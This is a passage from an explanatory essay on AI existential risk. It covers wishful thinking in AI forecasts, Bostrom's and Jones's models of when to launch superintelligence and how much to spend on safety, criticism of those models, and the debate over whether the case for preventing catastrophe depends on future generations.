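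These results concern human-level AI, whereas Maes was talking about uploading. Human-level AI wouldn't obviously save anyone's life, so AI Impacts thinks the law could still hold for predictions of uploading or of the Singularity itself. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker for the people who inspired the law. Maes's colleagues expected uploading to follow almost immediately after superhuman AI, so they had nearly as much reason to want that AI soon. Nobody has run the same test on a large collection of uploading predictions.

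### Can a wish explain a forecast of doom?

The Maes-Garreau law covers only hopeful predictions. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within twenty years is also predicting their own death. Wishful thinking should instead lead them to predict a date after their lifetime or to believe the danger is imaginary.

A defender of the theory could answer that the wish comes earlier in the reasoning. Someone who fears doom must believe both that AI will soon be enormously powerful and that this power will be used against people or without regard for them. The hope of immortality might help him accept the first belief, and he could then reluctantly accept the second because of arguments about how hard such a machine is to control. Yudkowsky fits this pattern, since he hoped for superintelligence before he came to fear it. But the hope still doesn't explain why such a person thinks AI will kill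 him.

Expecting doom may also be comforting. If everyone dies together, nobody misses anything, and a person who tries to prevent it has an important part to play. Terror management theory, an influential account of how people cope with mortality, suggests the opposite. According to the theory, people make death bearable by defending a culture that will outlast them, which gives them a kind of symbolic immortality that human extinction would also take away.

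*Apocalypse Now* (2025), an experiment published in *Death Studies*, tested how thoughts of extinction affect people. Thoughts of death came to mind most readily among those who were reminded of their own mortality and then watched an apocalyptic video, yet they defended their cultural worldview less. *Apocalypse Now* interprets this to mean that imagining extinction undermines the pursuit of symbolic immortality. The result counts against the idea that believing in doom comforts people, at least in the short term, though watching a video is very different from spending years convinced that the end is coming.

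People who expect the end of the world also differ in what they want to do about it. *Apocalypse Now*, from the UCI School of Social Ecology, describes a study in which people who believed humans were bringing about an imminent end saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. Those who believed divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. Campaigners against superintelligence want governments to act, so in this respect they differ from believers who leave the apocalypse to God.

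### Experiments on death and technology

The most direct experiment would be to remind some people, but not others, of their own death, then ask everyone when they expect the Singularity and whether they welcome it. Researchers have barely begun to approach this. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, called psychological studies of the Singularity "virtually nonexistent".

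Their own survey asked 159 Americans about their hopes and fears but did not measure fear of death. Older people felt slightly less positive about the Singularity (a correlation of −0.19). The escape theory predicts the opposite, because older people have less time left and so more to gain from a quick cure for ageing. The result is only suggestive, though, because age is a poor substitute for fear of death and older people may simply like new technology less.

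Experiments on faith in science come closer. In *Scientific faith*, Farias and colleagues (2013) reported that non-religious people believed more strongly in science after a reminder of death, but the experiment had only 60 participants. Zarzeczna and Preston (2025) tested a related question in *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat*. They asked 798 non-religious people in Britain and the United States to write about either their own death or dental pain. They excluded 98 who guessed the purpose and 3 who failed an attention check, leaving 697.

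Zarzeczna and Preston expected participants who wrote about death to find more spiritual meaning in science. They found no significant difference, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. They had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But the experiment may have been a weak test of whether fear of death has this effect, because only 35% of the participants who wrote about death expressed anxiety about it, and 29% said they were not afraid.

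Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories in 11 countries and confirmed that these reminders can bring thoughts of death to mind. Whether such thoughts then change what people believe is disputed.

Research on machines specifically has had mixed results. In six studies reported in *Humanoid versus non-humanoid robots*, Liu, Wan and Yi found that reminders of death made customers more reluctant to accept service from humanlike robots, apparently because such robots threatened their sense of human identity. In a master's thesis, *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, Ermut (2024) found no significant relationship between attitudes to AI and existential anxieties. Neither result suggests that people thinking about death generally turn to AI for comfort.

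Hopes for uploading and life extension fit the theory better. In surveys, people who are more afraid of death tend to approve more of mind uploading, and those who believe in an afterlife tend to approve less. Some experimental evidence also suggests that, after a reminder of death, reading about indefinite life extension makes men think less about death but has no such effect on women. Maes had guessed at a difference like this because she thought pregnancy and birth gave women a more concrete sense of renewing themselves. So fear of death probably makes some people like the idea of living on in a machine. But these findings concern only approval of the technology, and people can approve of it without believing that it will arrive soon.

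*God or the Machine* (2026) reports surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans in which more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. This link is hard to interpret. Believers may have less need of AI as a substitute for heaven, but they may also object to people playing God, which would produce the same result without any fear of death.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

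Even if the tests had shown that every forecaster predicted AI for the year before his death, it wouldn't follow that they were all wrong. A man who is terrified of cancer may check himself every morning and one day find a lump. His terror explains why he looked, but only a biopsy can show whether he has cancer. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of how someone came to hold it.

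The origin of a belief does matter when there is no other way to judge it. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking would make predictions less accurate, because people's wishes have no bearing on when human-level AI will appear. If an expert predicts 2040 without giving reasons, evidence that he badly wants it to be 2040 is a good reason to discount his opinion. His wishes matter much less if he gives an argument, because other people can check it.

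Kurzweil had the same motive for a prediction that came true and one that failed. In 1990, twenty years after his father's death, he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he predicted that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty, but it could not. The failed prediction concerned his own survival, where wishful thinking would be most likely to do damage, though two predictions are far too few to establish a pattern.

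Geraci studies the influence of the forecasts and sets aside whether they are plausible. Becker argues that they are mistaken, and his arguments don't depend on Kurzweil's grief for his father. He points out, for example, that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold. He takes this as evidence that progress gets harder.

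Sceptics can also be wrong, and wishes may influence their beliefs too. Becker quotes Brooks's warning in 2024 that another "AI winter", a period when progress stalls, might begin soon, but none has. Brooks may have had good reasons for his warning, but many people would find it comforting to think that nothing as disruptive as a singularity will happen in their lifetime.

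## How much AI risk would be worth taking if only people now alive counted?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age or disease. An aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent these deaths, so delaying it could also lead to people dying. Someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh those deaths against the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Bostrom compares the two in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Much of his earlier work stressed the value of future generations, but here he deliberately leaves them out.

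People who oppose building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas everyone now alive is already on course to die. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient today, but going without it carries a small risk every day, which adds up. Waiting for a better surgeon may be sensible, but not for so long that the disease kills the patient first.

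### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He then supposes that superintelligence reverses ageing, so that everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, someone can expect to live for roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. If it is launched now, people get 1,400 years with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise. If nobody ever launches it, they get 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when:

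(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *p* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is this high mostly because of the gain in lifespan. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, 60 years would count as 120 and the limit would rise to 67%.

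The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, not a risk Bostrom recommends. At a 90% risk, launching gives people 140 expected years instead of 40, but nine times out of ten they all die immediately. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. When readers took the 97% as the risk he found acceptable, he replied that the simple rule leaves out too much to justify that conclusion.

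The rule also compares launching now with never launching, but a comparison with launching later would be more useful. Even Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In his next model, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year and that one person in 40 dies each year before the launch.

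Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is better. Once the risk is down to 10%, waiting another year gains one point and loses about 2.25, so it is better to launch.

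The best moment lies in between. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies launching when the risk has fallen to:

*p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is about 19%. The table applies the formula to other cases.

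| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

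When the risk starts at 50%, an early launch is favoured if safety progress is very slow, because people would die waiting for very little extra safety, or very fast, because the safety work is soon finished. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth having.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 560,000 deaths a day in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the real number. The rate is too high because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. The real rate is about 0.76% a year. At that rate, if research removes 10% of the risk each year, it is worth waiting at least another year unless the risk is already below about 6%. At the model's 2.5% rate, that threshold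 is 19%.

In Bostrom's models, the best plan is often to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause is more useful at that stage because researchers can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. Before then, they can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. The pause is limited because he expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, then slower as researchers use up the easier improvements.

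If tests can show how dangerous the finished system is, developers don't need to set a launch date in advance. Bostrom models a series of tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 90% chance of killing everyone fails nearly every time, but the tests barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

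Other medical advances would make waiting less deadly. Suppose doctors were confident that within five years they could slow age-related decline by 90%. Bostrom suggests that it might then make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would still be alive at the end and no more would die during the delay than in ten years of waiting now. But waiting would become more dangerous if weaker AI systems made wars or engineered diseases more likely.

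### What the extra years are worth

So far, a year of life in the thirty-first century has counted as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about things that happen later, simply because they are later. Economists represent this with a discount rate, and at 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. The break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

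Discounting usually favours a later launch. People stand to gain extra centuries of life but might lose the next few decades, and discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries much more. It can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be far better, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

Bostrom also considers diminishing returns, which means that ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. In his middle case, twice as much life is worth about 1.7 times as much. People with these preferences are less willing to gamble the years they already have, so they prefer to wait longer.

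The next table uses Bostrom's formulas to show how these changes affect the date. In every row the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of years counts | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
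| 3% discount rate, life afterwards twice as good, diminishing returns | 8.4 years | 21% |

Better lives after the launch favour launching earlier, but only up to a point. Even if those lives were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years. The better life would be after the launch, the more it matters to survive the launch, so waiting remains worthwhile while research is cutting the risk quickly.

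### Priority to the worst off

The sums above add up everyone's years without regard to who gets them. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Those who are old or very ill also have less time to wait for the odds to improve.

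Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, because their lifespans are shorter. Their youth therefore doesn't give them more time to wait for advanced AI.

People disagree more about whether old people are badly off. They have few years left, but they have already had long lives. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, and living long past seventy brings little further benefit. This view would favour a much later launch, because a failed launch could take away young people's chance of reaching seventy, while a successful one would bring old people little benefit.

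Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If people value their time that much when they are old and ill, they would probably value it at least as much with their youth restored. This seems a good reply, though someone could still think that a child who dies at ten has lost something that a person who dies at eighty has not.

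### How a selfish person's answer depends on age and health

If the only choice were between building advanced AI now and never building it, selfish people of any age should accept a very high risk. A 20-year-old with 60 years left would break even at a risk of about 96%, and an 80-year-old with nine years left at about 99%. Age matters much more if waiting is possible.

The same formula works for one person if it uses that person's own chance of dying in the coming year. The table assumes that research removes 10% of the risk each year, that success brings 1,400 years of life, and that the person cares only about their own years of life. The death rates are rough figures for rich countries.

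| Person | Chance of dying this year without superintelligence | Launch now if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0% |
| Typical 60-year-old | 1% | 8% |
| Typical 80-year-old | 5% | 32% |
| Someone seriously ill | 50% | 87% |

The healthy 20-year-old gains nothing from launching this year, because her death rate is already as low as superintelligence is supposed to make it. If the risk started at 20%, she should wait until sometime in her forties, when her own health would start to matter more than further safety progress. The seriously ill person should want an immediate launch even if it would probably kill everyone.

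These two people could agree on all the facts and be equally selfish. Bostrom raises a related worry that if the people in charge at any given time are neither very old nor very sick, they may keep deciding to wait, and a younger group may have replaced them by the time they grow old.

### Jones on wealth and longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when people first adopt it. The risk worth taking depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives.

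Economists measure this with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich they already are. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. At 2 or 3 there is a ceiling that no amount of money can exceed. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that Jones's model accepts. (For the first row he used 1.01, which is almost the same as 1.)

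| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and lifespans twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

People who already live comfortably should not risk much to become richer, even infinitely richer, if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 2 or more. Poorer people should accept more risk because money still makes a big difference to them. The prospect of longer life would justify more risk for everyone, because extra years don't become less valuable as people get richer. Jones explains that a fall in ordinary death rates and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of staying alive.

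Jones's figures are far more cautious than Bostrom's, mostly because he assumes AI would raise lifespans from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom assumes a rise from 40 to 1,400. Under Bostrom's simple rule, doubling a lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. With Jones's discount rate of 1%, that falls to 25%, close to his own 26.5% and 29%. The two models are therefore largely alike in how they value longer life, but differ in how much of it AI is assumed to provide.

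In a second version, each year that people use AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. With γ at 1, they should use it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer at a total risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start at all, at either value of γ. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration, so these results show only how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

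### How much to spend on making AI safer

People can accept a risk and still pay a great deal to reduce it. A patient may agree to an operation with a 25% chance of death and still spend all her savings on a better surgeon. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) examines how much someone who cares only about people now alive would spend on safety, assuming that AI is coming.

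US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. How much to spend also depends on how far spending would reduce the risk. In his main example, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

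Because nobody knows the true numbers, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The average best budget was 8.1% of output. The best budget was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Counting even one future generation raises the budget in his main example to 29.5%.

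The average of 8.1% depends heavily on guesses about whether safety spending works. But the case for substantial spending is fairly robust, since the best choice in about two-thirds of the simulations was to spend at least 1% of output a year.

### Does delay harm the living?

Matthew Barnett uses Jones's work to argue that delaying AI harms people now alive. He reasons that any AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would almost certainly be able to transform medicine too, so a delay of years or decades would mean that many people die who could have lived much longer. He accepts that delay makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, or who is unusually cautious. But he thinks people who put the risk below about 15% should prefer speed for their own sake.

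Barnett is right that delay has victims, and campaigners for a pause should take them into account. His 15% is harder to defend as a general threshold. In Jones's model, someone with γ at 2 who expected AI to bring wealth but not a longer life should refuse any risk above 5%. The threshold also depends on how much delay would reduce the risk. Under Bostrom's formula, a 15% risk is low enough for an immediate launch if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If research halves the risk each year, it is better to wait about two years. At the real death rate of 0.76%, it is better to wait at least another year in both cases.

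### A delay of two or three days

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

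Suppose that superintelligence would end all 170,000 daily deaths as soon as it arrived, and that its benefits also arrive 2 to 3 days later. Between 340,000 and 510,000 more people would then die because of the delay. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average in a world of 8.2 billion people. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.004 to 0.006 percentage points, or between one chance in 24,000 and one in 16,000.

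The estimate of lives lost to delay is an upper bound. Even a superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to everyone, and it could not prevent every accident. Another company might provide the same cures without delay. If the launch would kill everyone, the people who die during the delay lose only a few days of life.

Nobody has measured how much the delay will reduce the risk, but if the risk is 10%, removing one two-thousandth of it would be enough to justify the delay. The delay could still achieve nothing if a less careful company builds superintelligence first. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because of AI's benefits and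 partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to slow down by itself, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about government bans, which might become permanent, drive the work into secret military programmes or require oppressive enforcement. But he expects time to be most valuable once the dangerous system exists, so a delay before then may add less safety per day.

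Much longer delays need a much bigger improvement in safety. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, the same method gives an upper bound of about 620 million lives lost to the delay, which would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who thinks the current risk is 5% could not justify the delay for the sake of people now alive, but someone who thinks it is 30% easily could, if the ten years were well used.

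### Who agreed to the operation?

The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks the restriction to people now alive is a "deniability clause". In his view, it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying that he was only exploring one point of view, while readers still come away thinking that speed is desirable. Häggström dreads policymakers reading the paper, much as MacAskill feared that selfish arguments about AI would produce accelerationists.

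Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he would not endorse this view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethical position, so it is useful to work out what it implies, as he did for the impersonal view in earlier papers. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but a weaker one of his confident statement that surgery is the right comparison, since that depends on leaving out everyone who might live later.

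Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Letting people die of old age while the world decides seems different from exposing them to a new danger that a few companies have created, even though nobody asks the dying whether they consent to a delay either. Most people would also live through a delay and could still change their minds.

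Treating a risk to everyone as the sum of the risks to each person raises a related problem. Under Bostrom's simple rule, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die, because life expectancy is the same in both cases. Yet hardly anyone would approve of killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom has answered that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to such unequal results. Both points are fair, but they also show that life expectancy alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Jones admits that his own model has a similar problem, and says that treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths could lead to more cautious limits.

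### Unequal gains and worse outcomes

The simple rule also assumes that everyone would get the longer life. Suppose that only a tenth of people could afford the treatment and everyone else kept their usual 40 years. The average lifespan after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. If they were also the poorest, giving priority to the worst off would favour delay.

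Bostrom's calculation also leaves out outcomes that may be worse than death. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep other people in permanent servitude, and the same medicine that gave people long lives could prolong their suffering. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

### What people want besides a long life

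Häggström also doubts that people would accept such risks. He guesses that the average person would accept less than a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to a thousand. Bostrom could reply that people may misjudge their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. Häggström calls overruling them on those grounds paternalism. He is only guessing what people would accept, but it is also only an assumption that everyone would want 1,400 years of life if they thought about it properly.

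Häggström, who is 58, also worries that AI might keep him from reaching 65. If he cared only about what Bostrom's model includes, he should want superintelligence fairly soon unless he thought the risk was high. But he also cares about future generations, which the model leaves out.

Bostrom thinks that concern for children and concern for parents roughly cancel out, but this covers only relatives who are already alive. It leaves out the hope many parents have for grandchildren not yet born, or a woman's wish that the town she grew up in will still be there in two hundred years. These are wishes of people now alive, so someone can give them weight without claiming that future people have any interests of their own.

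Even a modest wish for humanity to continue makes a large difference to when people should launch advanced AI. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own years of life should launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. Those who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity more likely to continue should wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

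## Does the case for preventing an AI catastrophe depend on future generations?

People who consider only the interests of those now alive may accept a high risk of extinction in return for much longer lives. They may also want to spend a great deal on reducing that risk. Since at least 2022, people who work on existential risk have disagreed about whether the possible deaths of eight billion people are reason enough for this work, or whether the case also depends on people who might live later.

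### Parfit's two wars

The British philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much bigger than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, though he thought most people see the second difference as bigger (Effective Altruism Forum, *Derek Parfit*).

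The first war would leave 82 million survivors in a world of 8.2 billion people. Killing them too would raise the death toll by about 1%, so someone who counts only people now alive should agree with the majority. Parfit's answer depends on the survivors' descendants. If they rebuilt civilization and ten billion people were born in every century for the next million years, 100 trillion more people would live. Rendall, who discusses Parfit's claim in a paper on population ethics, quotes an estimate that the war that killed everyone would be "something like a million times worse".

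Parfit later wrote that what matters most is how people respond to risks to humanity's survival. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden call this line of thought the long-run argument. They dispute it even for someone who weighs every generation equally, because they find that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

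### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the future could hold. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to have about 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and supposed that each could support ten billion people. That makes 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, so every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran human minds instead, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

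This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might delay settlement by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it and extinction loses all of it. Bostrom therefore reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible in total, should concentrate on reducing existential risk. (Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the cost of delay, but the Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* explains that writers often use it for the cost of extinction.)

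Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on giving distant centuries almost the same weight as this one. He thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting of the future, but even a low rate makes the figure far smaller. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future counts for only as much as 100 years at full weight, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about one year.

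Bostrom also asked what would follow if only existing people counted. If none of them would live to enjoy the settled universe, extinction would cut their lives short by about 40 years on average. He thought this loss was comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not always come first. If some of them might live that long, they would also have a reason to hurry, and would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. He works through this second case in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

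### "You and everyone you know"

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander argued that people seldom need to think about the distant future to see why AI risk matters. His warning about "you and everyone you know" relied on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, when readers under fifty could expect to be alive. He added that most longtermist-funded work on pandemics and nuclear war also aimed to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years.

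Alexander accepted that longtermists and people who care only about the present could disagree in principle. In his example, someone can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who ignores future generations has no reason to prefer either, while a longtermist would much rather prevent the war. But he admitted that he had to invent a guaranteed way of rescuing a billion people to make the example work.

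His more realistic comparison used money. With a world population of seven billion, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth about 7,000 present lives. Effective charities could save that many people for about $30 million, or a little over $4,000 each. Someone who cares only about the present should not object unless longtermists want to pay more than $30 million for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk. Alexander doubted that they did, because he thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more.

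MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thought that any agreement on what to do between people with this short-term concern and people concerned about future generations was fragile, and that people should promote what they fundamentally believe rather than whatever currently leads to the same actions. For example, people advised to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with more chicken, which doesn't help if the adviser's real concern was animals. Similarly, if AI progress slowed and the danger no longer seemed near, people who had joined because they feared for their own lives might leave.

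MacAskill also worried about bad futures in which humanity survives. People might solve alignment and then use AI to lock in poor values permanently, which he thought could destroy a large part of the future's expected value. Some versions would also be terrible for people now alive. But if the values suited the present generation and harmed only later ones, a warning about "you and everyone you know" would give people no reason to prevent that outcome.

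His third objection was a prediction that people who care only about the present would come to favour faster AI. Bostrom's 2026 paper supports the reasoning behind it. MacAskill had imagined people who thought the risk was small, but in Bostrom's models, people who give no weight to future generations can have reason to launch superintelligence even when the risk is large. In the same models, though, such people often do better to wait several years, so caring only about the present doesn't always mean wanting AI as soon as possible. The paper is also about what these people should want, so it isn't evidence of what they do want. Matthew Barnett fits the prediction, because he opposes delay out of concern for people alive today, but he is only one person.

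*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than is rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that lowered the risk from 30% to 19% might persuade a selfish developer to launch at once, whereas a more careful rival would have waited until the risk was 1%.

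### Whether to spend anything

Governments can justify some spending on preventing catastrophes without considering future generations. Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with what citizens would pay for its benefits.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a disaster from AI over the next century at 10%, from engineered pandemics at 3% and from full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 1.85% in the next decade. For the average American, that means roughly a 1% chance of being killed, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

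Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures that includes new vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for unfamiliar germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion, and value the benefits as follows:

- The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
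- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
- Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the extra years of life, worth $517 billion.

The benefits therefore exceed the cost even if the government ignores foreigners and everyone not yet born. The first step, which rests on Shulman and Thornley's judgement, is the least certain. They call 0.1 points a low bar and think 0.5 is a better estimate.

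AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the package could pass this test even if that money were wasted. But the AI spending also has a good case of its own. At the same values, the benefit to living Americans alone would justify $10 billion if it lowered the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. Counting future generations would change the answer only if the spending lowered the risk by less than that.

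### How much to spend

Concern for present people also justifies spending much more than governments do now. In most of Jones's cases, the best budget for the United States was at least 1% of output a year. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe.

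Counting future generations can still raise the best budget enormously. In Jones's model, it increases the loss from a catastrophe and changes nothing else. The table uses his main example, in which the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. The first two budgets are his, and the others come from putting larger losses into his formula.

| What extinction would destroy | Best budget, as a share of output each year for ten years | Risk that remains |
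|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Those lives and two future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| A thousand times the value of those lives | 77% | 0.50% |
| A million times the value of those lives | 98.5% | 0.50% |

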